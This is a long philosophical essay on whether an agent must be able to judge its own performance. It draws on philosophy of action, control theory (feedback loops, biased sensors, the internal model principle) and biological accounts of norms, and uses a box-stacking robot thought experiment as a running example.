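# Self-assessment and agency: whether a capable agent must be able to judge its own performance

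## What the claim says

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Few writers on the subject would object to this definition, since it leaves open what acting requires. Human agents usually judge their actions as well as perform them. A carpenter who hangs a door looks at the gap along the frame, sees that a hinge sits too low and takes the screws out again. Some philosophers and theorists hold that this judging is part of agency itself, so that a thing that never judged its own performance would not act at all. Others think it is a useful extra that many agents lack. Engineers who build artificial agents face a form of the same disagreement, because they have to decide whether the part that acts should also do the checking.

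### The terms

Writers on agency disagree about how much the word covers. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, defines an agent as anything that acts in an environment, and its examples include a worm, the wind, gravity and a lamp. Philosophers mostly use a much stricter definition, in which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, or roughly, for a reason. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) collected definitions from robotics, artificial intelligence and theoretical biology and reduced them to one they hoped nobody would dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, in a particular environment, according to some goal or norm.

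This is a good starting point because it is neutral on the dispute. It requires a standard that the system can meet or miss. Planets do not satisfy this requirement because, as Barandiaran and colleagues remark, they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. But the system does not have to compare its behavior with the standard. A central question in the dispute is whether anything that can fail must also be able to register its failures.

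Recent definitions of agency from computing mostly don't mention self-assessment. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) calls for a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour with planning over several steps, and an up-to-date representation of the environment's state. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires systems to persist over time, decide for themselves when to act, pursue goals and cope with open environments. The absence of self-assessment from both lists is only weak evidence that agents can lack it, since an author may well have taken it to be part of pursuing a goal.

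Execution is selecting actions and carrying them out. Evaluation is comparing an action, a plan or a result with a standard. A standard is whatever determines what counts as success or failure for the behaviour in question, such as a door that closes flush or a room at twenty degrees. Self-assessment is an agent's evaluation of its own performance, by any mechanism. A machine that throws out dented boxes evaluates the boxes, not its own performance, and it may have no means of telling whether it throws out the right ones. The definition doesn't require language or consciousness, though some kinds of self-assessment may need them.

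### A robot that stacks boxes

Suppose that an engineer builds a robot arm to stack boxes on a pallet, and builds it in five versions.

- Version A replays fixed movements. The engineer recorded them once, and the arm repeats them whether or not a box lies under the gripper.
- Version B corrects its position from a camera. It measures the distance between the gripper and the spot where the next box should go, and moves so as to shrink that distance. Such a measured difference between a current state and a target state is an error signal.
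- Version C registers a fallen stack as its own failure. For this it needs a standard for the finished stack, and also some way of telling a stack that fell through bad placement from one that a passing forklift knocked over.
- Version D estimates, before it lifts anything, whether a stack will hold, and declines the doubtful ones.
- Version E asks whether its way of stacking is justified, for instance whether the time it saves is worth the corners it crushes. An explicit judgement of this kind, about whether one's own belief or action is justified, is a reflective judgement.

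Each version of the arm keeps the abilities of the one before it, but only to keep the example simple. An engineer could build an arm that predicts collapses fairly well but never detects one when it happens.

The versions also differ in what their standards cover. Version B's standard covers only the position of the gripper, so its error signal will be zero if it places the sixth box precisely, even if the bottom box has just given way. Version A has a standard too, which the engineer applied by watching the test runs and re-recording the movements until the boxes stood. Its evaluator (the component or person that scores the actions) is outside the machine and may not be present when the arm is working.

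### Three readings of "must"

The claim that a capable agent must be able to judge its own performance can mean at least three things, and people often treat an argument for one as support for another.

On the constitutive reading, self-assessment is part of what makes something an agent, so nothing can be an agent without it. Dias Ferreira (2026) makes a claim of this form in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*. He lists five elements of agency: perception, intent, a weighing of what matters in the situation, constraint, and feedback, by which he means revising the other four in light of the results of behaviour. He writes that a system that entirely lacks any one of these is not an agent, however capable it is otherwise. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so the claim is a proposed definition.

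The more modest practical reading holds that an agent can exist without self-assessment but fails at hard tasks. Experiments bear directly on this reading. No task score could refute Dias Ferreira's claim, which only a conceptual argument or a clear case of an agent without feedback could challenge. The historical reading holds that an agent's present competence comes from having been evaluated during its training or evolution. That evaluation may have ended before the agent first acted on its own.

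The Writer, an automaton Jaquet-Droz built in 1774, shows how the constitutive reading differs from the practical one. Dias Ferreira mentions it among the forerunners of artificial agents and describes the behaviour of such automata as mostly pre-arranged. If the Writer never blotted a letter, it would lose nothing by being unable to check its work, because its task holds no surprises. The practical reading would then give no reason to exclude it. Under the constitutive reading, its inability to judge its own work would still rule it out as an agent, however sophisticated its writing became.

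For a practical need that leaves the constitutive question open, Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, supply a case that they take from Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system has learned the regularities of a traffic light and predicts green, yellow and red accurately. Then the light breaks, and the system has nothing to fall back on. One can see why its owner would want it to notice that its predictions have stopped holding. Whether it was an agent on the day before the fault is another matter, and the fault does not decide it. (Rafiee and Sutton draw a bolder conclusion, that a system able to cope would differ in kind. Their example also mixes two abilities, since coping with a broken light takes intervention, such as triggering a crossing signal or finding the fault, as well as noticing that something is wrong.)

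The historical reading can be true even of a system that does not assess itself. In supervised learning, people label a set of examples, and a training procedure compares the system's outputs with the labels and adjusts the system until the two agree well enough. As Rafiee and Sutton point out, the finished system then gives its answers without any access to whether they are right. Evaluation during training shaped the system, but the system evaluates nothing at run time, when it is finished and acting.

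*What does it mean to be an agent?* (Naidoo, 2023) distinguishes causal explanations from constitutive ones. Causal explanations concern events that follow one another in time, while constitutive explanations concern a thing's parts and their organisation at a given time. For example, a glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, whatever happened to it in the furnace. History therefore cannot settle the constitutive question, because a record of past evaluation is a causal account and by itself leaves open what the agent contains now. Naidoo adds that things of different composition can share a capacity. So even if the constitutive reading is true, an engineer could not use it to decide which mechanism to install.

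Neighbouring fields have had trouble with the same boundary. Embodied cognition is the view that the body shapes or makes up part of thinking. Its critics charge that defenders call the body's role constitutive when it is merely causal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Embodied Cognition*. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, separated contextual, enabling and constitutive roles, but Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objected that their taxonomy does not draw its lines clearly. Self-assessment has similar hard cases. An animal that could not correct its course might starve within days, but course correction could be either part of its agency or a condition for staying alive long enough to have any. Distinguishing the three readings does not settle which it is,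 but it does clarify what the disagreement would be about.

### Who judges, and by whose standard

The phrase "its own assessment" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the agent does the assessing, or that the measure of success comes from the agent. Rafiee and Sutton separate these meanings in a paper that compares methods in artificial intelligence with enactive theories, which hold that perceiving and thinking consist in active engagement with the world. For each method, they ask whether the system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria of success arise from the system or someone imposes them.

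A supervised learner fails on both counts, since its labels supply both the verdict and the standard. A classical planning program checks whether stated conditions hold, usually with a yes or a no, and does not grade its performance as it goes along. A control system such as Version B does better, because at every moment it has a graded measure of how far it is from its target. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, extends the judgement over time, so the system can rate a whole course of behaviour by its results, including delayed ones. Yet the engineer chose B's target, and a designer writes the reward function. These methods therefore differ a good deal in who does the judging but hardly at all in who sets the standard. Rafiee and Sutton see partial exceptions in systems that reward themselves for learning progress or build goals out of their own experience,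 but they think no machine yet has standards that arise from its own organisation.

They also place large language models with the supervised learners, contending that these models cannot evaluate their own outputs without outsourcing the evaluation to external signals. This is hard to reconcile with Dias Ferreira's description of current AI agents as revising plans and evaluating their progress against goals. Part of the conflict may come from the word "external". A program that runs a test on its own code gets a signal from outside, but so does the carpenter who looks at the gap beside her door. An outside signal can be evidence, which the agent still has to compare with a standard, or a finished verdict, which replaces the agent's own evaluation.

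A standard can also belong to one individual while someone else judges and acts by it. Barandiaran and colleagues mention a doctor operating on a patient. The patient's body determines what counts as recovery, but the doctor judges whether the treatment is working and acts accordingly.

Versions B, C and D of the robot all evaluate something about their own work by standards that the engineer wrote. Version E is harder to classify. It can question the engineer's standard, but it needs a further standard to do so, and if the engineer supplied that one too, E is still relying on an imposed standard. Constitutivists in ethics would try to avoid this problem by appealing to standards that are part of action itself.

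### Which version is the first agent

Applying the constitutive claim to the five robots raises the question of where to draw a line, and much of the dispute is about that question.

Poole and Mackworth's definition admits version A, as well as the lamp. The best-known definition in artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, requires sensors as well as effectors but not evaluation, so it excludes A and admits B. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, illustrates the definition with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. A table specifies its behaviour: on a dirty square it sucks, on the clean left square it moves right, and on the clean right square it moves left. The table includes no step for comparing a result with a standard.

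The usual objection to starting so low is that a thermostat would then count as an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) observes that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, because it merely reacts and has no internal dynamics for evaluating or acting on alternatives. Version B is much like a thermostat, except that it has an arm. An intuition about thermostats is weak support for a theory, but the paper's reason for it suggests that agency begins later than version B, and perhaps later than C, at around version D, which has an alternative to stacking and weighs it.

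Dias Ferreira is harder to place in the series. He credits the cyberneticians Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with showing that a system can be goal-directed just by sensing a gap between its current and target states and acting to reduce it, as B does. But he objects that such feedback cannot determine which of several targets matters or whether to act at all. His minimum doesn't require the capacity to decide whether to act either, so a system that acts only when told can qualify. He therefore requires more than B has and less than D has, plus the ability to weigh what matters, which none of the box robots obviously does. The 2025 criteria divide systems differently from the series. They exclude purely reactive systems, probably including B, but would admit a planner that tracks every box on the pallet and never judges its own stacking.

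Disagreement at the upper end can be partly about what the word "agent" means. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they reflect on their motives and care which ones they act on. His view presupposes that some agents don't reflect in this way. Alfred Mele, defending the ordinary theory of intentional action, likewise separates what it takes to act at all from what it takes to act with self-control or autonomy. Someone who reserves the word "agent" for version E may therefore mean a refined kind of agent, and if so, they need not disagree with someone who uses the word from version B onward.

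Barandiaran and colleagues would probably not count any of the five as agents. On their account, a bacterium that swims towards nutrients is an agent because the norm it follows comes from its own need to keep itself going. They think robots are usually called agents because their performance suits an observer or a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry concludes that, on this view, artificial systems lack even minimal agency. The robots are ruled out because the standard they follow is not their own, however well they judge their performance.

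The line between agents and other systems may also have no fixed place. Russell and Norvig say that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not an absolute division of the world into agents and non-agents. If so, the constitutive claim amounts to a recommendation about how to use the word "agent". Barandiaran and colleagues object that this leads to a regress. If an observer has to mark off the agent from its surroundings, then the observer is also an agent, whom another observer must mark off, and so on. The regress concerns an agent's boundaries, but they hold that its standards can't depend on an observer either, and that an onlooker's judgement of whether behaviour is adequate does not give the system a norm. An engineer deciding how to model a vacuum cleaner can ignore the regress, because the model, unlike a general theory of agency, does not have to explain what makes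 the engineer an agent.

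## Correcting course: whether feedback is already self-assessment

The weakest version of the claim is that an agent must be able to correct its course. When its behaviour drifts from a target, something in the agent must respond to the drift and reduce it. Version B of the box-stacking arm does this with its camera. People who defend the weakest claim usually hold both that acting requires such feedback and that feedback is already a simple kind of self-assessment. These are separate claims, since acting could require feedback even if feedback involved no assessment.

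### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt tied action to correction in "The Problem of Action" (1978). Donald Davidson's theory, the leading one at the time, held that a movement is an action because the agent's beliefs and desires cause it. Davidson himself described a case that troubles this theory. A climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of the rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. The right belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. As Di Nucci argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, such cases are convincing because the agent has lost control.

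For Frankfurt, a movement is an action if the person guides it while it happens, whatever its causes. Behaviour is purposive if its course adjusts to compensate for interfering forces and the adjustment has a different explanation from the interference. A gate that the wind blows open and then shut fails the second condition, because the wind explains both movements. Purposive behaviour is action only if the agent guides it. Carafa cites Frankfurt's example of pupils widening as the light fades, which is purposive but not guided by the person.

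Correcting course through feedback does not require judgement. Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by strings. Only the first spider is active, and he thought the same contrast separates a person's actions from mere movements of the body. If he was right, action in general cannot require faculties that spiders lack, such as reflective judgement.

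Frankfurt's other well-known case is a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car, because he is prepared to intervene and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control and thinks it has to be passive, because if control were itself something the agent does, explaining action in terms of control would be circular.

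In *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint suggests that an agent is a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, in a way that moves the device and its surroundings towards a target configuration in many different environments. A car with hard-coded turns can drive a precisely known route without feedback, but it needs sensors once there are other vehicles in unknown positions. The simplest design connects sensor readings directly to movements, so the car edges left when a vehicle comes too close on the right, much as a thermostat turns on the heater when the room is too cold. More advanced cars simulate many possible plans, check each for collisions and progress, follow the one they select, and then read their sensors again.

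This last design evaluates plans before acting on them, which a thermostat never does. But Flint warns against treating internal search as the only route to sophisticated behaviour. A tree grows less where something blocks the sunlight, regrows lost limbs and shifts its roots when its water source moves, and as far as anyone knows it runs no search. Flint makes a good case that agents need feedback in practice when their environment changes. But his argument excludes the hard-coded car from agency only because his definition requires success across many environments. The feedback he describes also only requires behaviour to depend on its consequences, and a tree's growth can depend on light without any part of the tree evaluating that growth.

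### A loop that cannot register its failure

A small calculation shows how far apart correction and assessment can be. Let x(t) be a gripper's distance from its target in millimetres after t steps, starting at zero. On each step the controller applies a correction u(t), and a random disturbance w(t) with mean zero and variance 1 pushes the gripper one way or the other:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

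Without correction, the variance grows by 1 at every step and reaches 100 after 100 steps, so the gripper is typically about 10 mm off. If the controller sets u(t) = −x(t), it cancels the whole displacement each time. Then x(t+1) = w(t), and the variance stays at 1.

In the corrected loop, each error is just the latest disturbance. The controller has done everything it could, yet the error signal is hardly ever zero, because it measures the gripper's position, not the controller's performance. If a weaker controller removes only a tenth of each error, the variance settles at about 5.3, five times what it needs to be, and nothing in the loop detects this. A controller that overshoots, with u(t) = −1.9x(t), ends up with the same variance. An engineer could add a check that records the errors. Successive errors mostly have the same sign when the corrections are too weak and mostly alternate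 in sign when they are too strong. That check would assess the controller's performance, but the feedback loop works without it.

Suppose the sensor reads 5 mm too high. The controller responds to x(t) + 5, so the position becomes x(t+1) = −5 + w(t). The gripper's position averages −5, while the measured error averages zero with a variance of 1. After the first step, the readings are identical to those of a healthy loop given the same disturbances. No calculation on these readings could tell the two loops apart, so the added check would pass as well. If the controller had a record that it started on target, it could have detected the fault from its first reading, which was 5. The mean squared error is 26, of which 25 comes from the bias. If the controller had done nothing, the mean squared error after t steps would have been t, which is lower than 26 for the first 25 steps.

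Judged by its sensor reading, the gripper's feedback loop regulates well. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs, and the gripper's controller likewise controls its reading. The gripper's actual position matches that reading only as far as the sensor is accurate. A second sensor would help by showing when the two readings disagree, but it would take further evidence to tell which sensor was wrong.

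### What control theory proves

Two results from control theory may seem to give feedback a larger role than this. Engineers distinguish open-loop control, which acts without measuring the state of the system, from closed-loop control, in which a measurement affects the action. Touchette and Lloyd (2001), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a throttle and a hand brake as examples of open-loop control. In an earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they proved a limit on how much measuring can add. The limit concerns entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. The result is

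ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is how much closed-loop control reduces the system's entropy. ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without measurement, and I(X;C) is the mutual information, which is the number of bits the controller's state C carries about the system's state X.

In their simplest example, the system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. Without a measurement, the odds remain even whatever the controller does. A controller that reads the state can flip every 1 to a 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to the gripper. If the disturbances are normally distributed, reducing the spread of its position from 10 mm to 1 mm in a single move removes about 3.3 bits of entropy. Shifts made without measurement cannot remove any, so the controller must have at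 least 3.3 bits of information about the position.

The theorem allows some kinds of control without feedback. A mechanism that forces every starting state into the same final state needs no measurement. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an exposition of the theorem, compares ear plugs, which reduce noise without measuring it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which measure the incoming sound and play its inverse. Having information also doesn't guarantee good control. In a game where the player must match a hidden five-bit string, a player could read the whole string and still enter it with every bit flipped, every time.

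The bound also doesn't depend on whether the system ends up in the right place. The gripper with the biased sensor clusters as tightly around −5 as one with an unbiased sensor does around zero, and its readings carry just as much information about its position, so the two loops are equally good by this measure. Touchette and Lloyd themselves say that control takes more than limiting entropy.

The internal model principle comes closer to suggesting that a good controller must know something. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a regulator that keeps working when the system's parameters change slightly needs both feedback of the variable it regulates and a model, inside the loop, of the dynamics of the signals it must follow or resist.

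Suppose a steady push moves the gripper 2 mm on every step, on top of the random disturbances. The rule u(t) = −x(t) leaves it 2 mm off on average, because each correction comes after the push. The engineer can keep a running total of, say, a quarter of every past error and subtract that total from each correction. The total rises until it averages 2 mm, and the average error drops to zero. This total is a model of a constant push in the minimal sense that the theorem requires.

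The controller here models the push, not its own performance. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates the principle for a very general class of systems and explicitly identifies what is modelled as the "outside world". He assumes that the controller receives no outside signal while tracking is perfect. To stay on target then, its states have to change in step with the world's, and in this sense it contains a copy of the world's dynamics. *The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language explanation of the result, calls the assumptions "pretty strong" and treats the word "model" as an interpretation added to the mathematics. Wonham himself says that the principle represents only a "primitive" intelligence and leaves adaptation and learning open.

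The running total would not help the gripper with the biased sensor. The gripper's measured error already averages zero, so the total has nothing to accumulate. The theorem does not apply to that loop because the loop feeds back a distorted reading instead of the variable itself, but the controller cannot detect the distortion.

### The thermostat

A thermostat that keeps a room at twenty degrees fits Frankfurt's description of purposive behaviour. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns on the heater. If the room stays warm all evening, it is still ready to intervene, like the driver on the hill. Frankfurt could exclude it only by saying that a mechanism guides the behaviour, as with the pupil. But the pupil's mechanism belongs to a person, who can be distinguished from it, while a thermostat is nothing but its mechanism. So either the thermostat guides its own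 behaviour or the account needs a further test for when a mechanism's activity counts as the agent's.

Di Nucci admits that defenders of guidance still have to show that it is sufficient for agency. In *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, Winning (2019) treats agents as control systems but distinguishes autonomous controllers from mere regulators. He argues that control based on preferences is necessary and sufficient for agency. This preference requirement would probably exclude the thermostat, even though it uses feedback.

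The thermostat is an equally awkward case for the idea that feedback is self-assessment. If the boiler fails on a winter night and the temperature falls to twelve degrees, the thermostat goes on calling for heat until morning, exactly as it would if someone had left a window open. It compares the room's temperature with a standard but cannot detect that its own switching no longer has any effect. One could reply that the room's temperature is partly the result of the thermostat's switching, so checking the temperature is already a way of checking its performance. This is right if "self-assessment" is used loosely enough. But that use makes the weakest version of the claim easy to satisfy, and it allows a device to assess itself all night without detecting that it is failing.

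### Actions too fast to correct

Fast actions raise the opposite problem, because they seem to happen without feedback. A thrower cannot change a dart's flight after releasing it. Even if the throwing ends at the release, the last part of the arm's swing is too quick to correct by sight. A rapid eye movement, or saccade, usually ends within a tenth of a second, too soon for the eye's new view to correct it. Engineers and physiologists call such movements ballistic. The brain may adjust them using a copy of its own motor command. That would be a kind of feedback, but it would not include any information about where the dart went.

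Frankfurt's defenders can reply that guidance requires only that the agent be ready to make corrections. This works for the coasting driver but less well for the dart, because Frankfurt also required the agent to be in a position to intervene, and after the release the thrower isn't. The defender could count the whole episode, including the aiming and the chance to hold back, or could look to the next throw, which the player will adjust after seeing where this dart landed. Later adjustments explain how players improve, but someone who throws one dart in a lifetime, with eyes closed at the release, has still thrown it. It is safer to say that an *agent* needs the general capacity to correct its behaviour, even if some of its actions leave no time to use it.

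Resting guidance on readiness also makes action depend on things that never happen. Imagine that the coasting driver has a passenger who would seize the wheel if he tried to steer. He never tries, and the car rolls down the hill as before. But he can no longer intervene, so on Frankfurt's account he no longer guides the car, even though the passenger did nothing. Di Nucci finds a related conflict within Frankfurt's work. In 1969 Frankfurt had argued that a person can be responsible for an action despite being unable to do otherwise, using a case in which someone stands by to interfere but never needs to. Di Nucci argues that this argument fails if action requires guidance. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* offers the guidance account some support by describing a bystander who would step in to *enable* an action, and concludes that what would happen is sometimes relevant to what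 an agent can do. The driver may then have lost an ability when the passenger got in, though it remains odd to say that he also stopped driving.

It is also unclear what readiness is. A driver who has fallen asleep keeps all his skills but is not ready to intervene, so readiness seems to require that something in him is sensitive to the car's course at the time. If that means watching the road, he is monitoring himself throughout the descent, and the reply no longer covers movements that end before watching could help. If readiness is only a disposition to intervene if the car swerves far enough, it can cover more cases, but the driver may reach the bottom of the hill without having assessed anything.

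## Success and failure for the agent itself

A thermostat that calls for heat all night from a dead boiler fails the people in the house, but its failure makes no difference to the thermostat. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from its food starves. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists think this difference explains why a bacterium can be an agent and a thermostat can't. It also suggests an argument that agents must be able to register their own failures:

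1. An agent can act well or badly.
2. The standard that separates acting well from acting badly must hold for the agent itself, and not only for an observer.
3. A standard holds for an agent only if the agent can detect departures from it.
4. So the ability to detect its own failures is part of what makes something an agent.

The first step is fairly safe. Barandiaran and colleagues support it with the example of Parkinson's tremors. The patient's own body produces them, but they don't count as her actions, because no goal or norm of hers governs them.

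Most of the argument's problems come from step 3, which can be called the detection premise. It is false if it means that the agent must detect every failure. Someone who posts a letter to a friend's old address has failed by her own standard, even if she never finds out. The premise has to be about a general ability to detect failures, which she has even though it didn't help her this time.

### Staying alive as a standard

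In biological versions of the argument, the agent's own standard comes from the way living things produce themselves. A cell makes the enzymes that build its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. In "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production alone is not enough, because a system either produces itself or has fallen apart. Suppose a cell has ten units of stored energy, uses one unit an hour and dies at zero. It is producing itself after one hour and after nine, so by this standard it is doing equally well at both times.

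Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. A system's limits of viability are the conditions beyond which it cannot continue, such as zero energy for the cell. An adaptive system can distinguish changes that bring it closer to those limits from changes that take it further away, and it acts to reverse the dangerous ones. Two adaptive cells with four units of energy left will respond differently if one is gaining energy and the other is losing it. On this view adaptivity includes self-monitoring, since something in the system has to be sensitive to whether its condition is improving or worsening. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it is not adaptive, because when the wax runs low it burns as before until it goes out.

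Barandiaran and colleagues, including Di Paolo, consider three conditions jointly necessary and sufficient for agency. The first is individuality, which means that the system itself marks off what belongs to it. A gas in a container fails this condition because only the container holds it together. The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. A kitten warmed by its mother is not acting, although the warmth serves its needs. The third is normativity, which means that the system regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own. The tremors lack this regulation.

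Asymmetry was the hardest of the three to define. A gliding bird spends little energy of its own, and once someone is in the air, a dive from a cliff looks physically much like a fall. The authors' solution was to say that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third adds the asymmetry, since over some interval T the agent's state changes p, a part of Q. The diver changes p by jumping, and gravity then causes most of the motion. None of these equations includes a comparison of the result with a norm.

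The authors come close to the detection premise when they explain the normativity condition. They write that norms arise from conditions that "both enable and demand" that a system distinguish between different outcomes, and they quote Di Paolo's description of an action as a process that begins with the sensing of a negative tendency. But their formal definition only requires the system to change its interaction adaptively, meaning that the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system. A change can help without the system detecting anything. A cell might open its pores on a fixed chemical rhythm, in a pond where food happens to drift past at the right times. Opening the pores keeps the cell alive, so the cell seems to satisfy the definition, yet it would open them on the same schedule in an empty pond.

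The authors probably wouldn't want this cell's pores to qualify it as an agent, because they also say that an agent compensates for deviations from its norm. They could require in their definition that an agent detect those deviations. The definition would then support step 4, but only because it assumes the detection premise.

### Whether survival matters to the cell

Another objection is that a system can maintain itself without valuing anything. A cell that stops repairing its membrane will cease to exist, but this causal fact does not imply that the cell values its existence or that ceasing to exist is bad for it.

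Defenders often reply with an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing by inertia, an organism exists only as long as it keeps doing certain things. Jonas concluded that "to be" is the "intrinsic goal" of metabolism. His observation explains why an organism's activity affects whether it survives, but it doesn't show that survival is a goal rather than a result, because a candle flame also exists only as long as it keeps burning.

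Adaptivity offers a better reply, because an organism counteracts threats to its existence and a flame does not. But a robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low also counteracts a threat. The defender can answer that the robot, unlike the organism, does not produce its own parts. Valuing would then require both a precarious existence and some sensitivity to what threatens it. This proposal is reasonable, but it makes detection part of valuing, so it cannot be independent evidence for the detection premise.

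A more modest reply is to use "value" in a thin sense. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an event becomes valued for an agent when the agent has to compensate for it, and they call this process sense-making. If that is all valuing means, a bacterium values sugar much as a plant needs water. The objection is then much weaker, but the argument no longer supports the claim that agents make judgements in the ordinary sense.

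Survival is also sometimes the wrong standard. A Pacific salmon that swims upriver to spawn dies soon afterwards, and it might live longer if it turned back. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that do not come from metabolism, since habits and social practices can also sustain themselves. Such norms help explain the behavior of a person who gives up sleep to finish a novel. It is less clear how they apply to the salmon, since spawning ends the fish's life and does not sustain a habit.

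### Errors that the system can detect

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, also tries to derive norms from the thermodynamics of processes. He distinguishes two basic kinds of normativity, functional and representational, and his requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors concerns the representational kind. For Bickhard, an organism represents its situation by indicating that some interaction is possible in it. If a frog is set to flick out its tongue and swallow something, but the tongue comes back empty, the interaction has not gone as indicated, and the indication is false for the frog as well as for a biologist watching it.

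His main reason for the requirement is that an organism cannot learn from its errors, or use them to guide its behavior, unless it can detect them. This is true, but it supports the practical reading of the claim, that agents without self-assessment do badly at hard tasks. It does not show that an error the organism cannot detect is not an error.

Now suppose that the frog swallows a lead pellet. If its state indicated only that it could flick its tongue and swallow, there was no error, because it did both. If its state indicated food, there was an error, but the only sign of it may be that the frog is still hungry an hour later, with nothing to connect the hunger to the pellet. Bickhard requires only that error be *potentially* detectable. With enough time and equipment, almost any error is detectable, so the requirement rules out almost nothing unless it is limited to what the frog can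 detect with its own present capacities. With that limit, it excludes some errors that biologists would readily attribute to frogs.

### Failures that nobody registers

Tyler Burge rejects the detection premise in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009), where he holds that simple organisms act under norms that they cannot represent. He defines action as coordinated behaviour of the whole organism that comes from its central behavioural capacities. A paramecium (a single-celled organism with no nervous system) acts when it turns its gullet towards food and eats, because the whole organism is involved, but not when proteins pass through its membrane. It can eat well or badly without comparing its eating with anything.

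Burge's case of the male grouse is a more direct challenge. The grouse will copulate with a stuffed grouse, a dead one or another male if it sees the other bird as in the female's mating position. It can tell these apart by sight, but the instinct overrides the differences. In a passage that Winning quotes, Burge says that the grouse "could not monitor or adjust" its behaviour after the initial stimulus. He still counts the behaviour as action because it involves the whole animal and perception guides it. If he is right, the grouse acts and fails without being able to use any sign of failure while it acts.

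A defender of the detection premise could say that a grouse detects plenty of other failures, such as a missed landing, so failing to detect one kind doesn't mean it lacks the general ability. That reply is harder to make for the paramecium, unless it turns out to monitor its eating. But Winning points out that Burge gives examples of central and peripheral capacities without a criterion for telling them apart. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio also complain that Burge relies more on intuition than on rigorous concepts. His account therefore offers little to persuade someone who doubts that the grouse is acting.

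Evolutionary accounts of function also allow a trait to fail without anything detecting the failure. On the usual version, a trait's function is whatever earlier copies of it did that led natural selection to favour it. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. A heart that pumps too little is malfunctioning, even if nothing in the body detects it. These accounts also explain the case of the salmon, whose ancestors left descendants by spawning.

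This standard doesn't depend on an observer, but that may not be enough for step 2. Selection favours whatever spreads through a population, which can be bad for the individual, as the salmon's death suggests. One could say that the fish has succeeded by its lineage's standard but not by its own. So evolutionary accounts show that an agent can fail by some standard without detecting it, but leave open whether that is a failure *for* the agent. If evolutionary theorists deny that failure has to be failure for the agent, they are disputing step 2, not the detection premise.

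### Parts that check other parts

Winning has a different objection to evolutionary accounts, and it leads to the best case for linking standards to detection. He imagines mice whose hearing has become tuned, over many generations, to a frequency in the sound that a local hawk makes. Then a mutation produces hawks that are almost silent at that frequency, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. Its hearing has malfunctioned if selection favoured detecting hawks, but not if selection favoured detecting predators that are noisy at that frequency. Both descriptions fit the evolutionary history, and nothing in the history settles which is correct. Winning calls this a generality problem and finds it in accounts based on self-maintenance too, because an organism maintains itself in several ways, each of which can be described broadly or narrowly.

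To solve the problem, something has to fix the level of detail at which performances count as the same or different. Winning thinks a checking mechanism can do this, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland. In "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), Haugeland described a community of simple creatures that conform to one another and censure deviation. Censure here includes smiles that encourage a behaviour as well as shocks that discourage it. To enforce the rule that a chess king moves one square at a time, the players have to respond differently to kings than to other pieces, and differently to moves of one square than to moves of two. Their responses determine the rule, and the creatures need no beliefs about it.

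Haugeland's creatures censure one another, but in Winning's example of an automated factory, the censuring happens inside a single system. Worker robots make things, while other robots patrol the floor and send faulty workers for repair or scrap. How the patrols sort workers determines what counts as a malfunction in that factory, even if nobody designed the factory or is watching it. Cells contain mechanisms of this kind. Proteins must fold into the right shape to work, and many fold in a compartment called the endoplasmic reticulum. When too many unfolded proteins build up there, sensor proteins start a response. The cell may make more of the molecules that help with folding, slow down production or, in severe cases, destroy itself in an orderly way.

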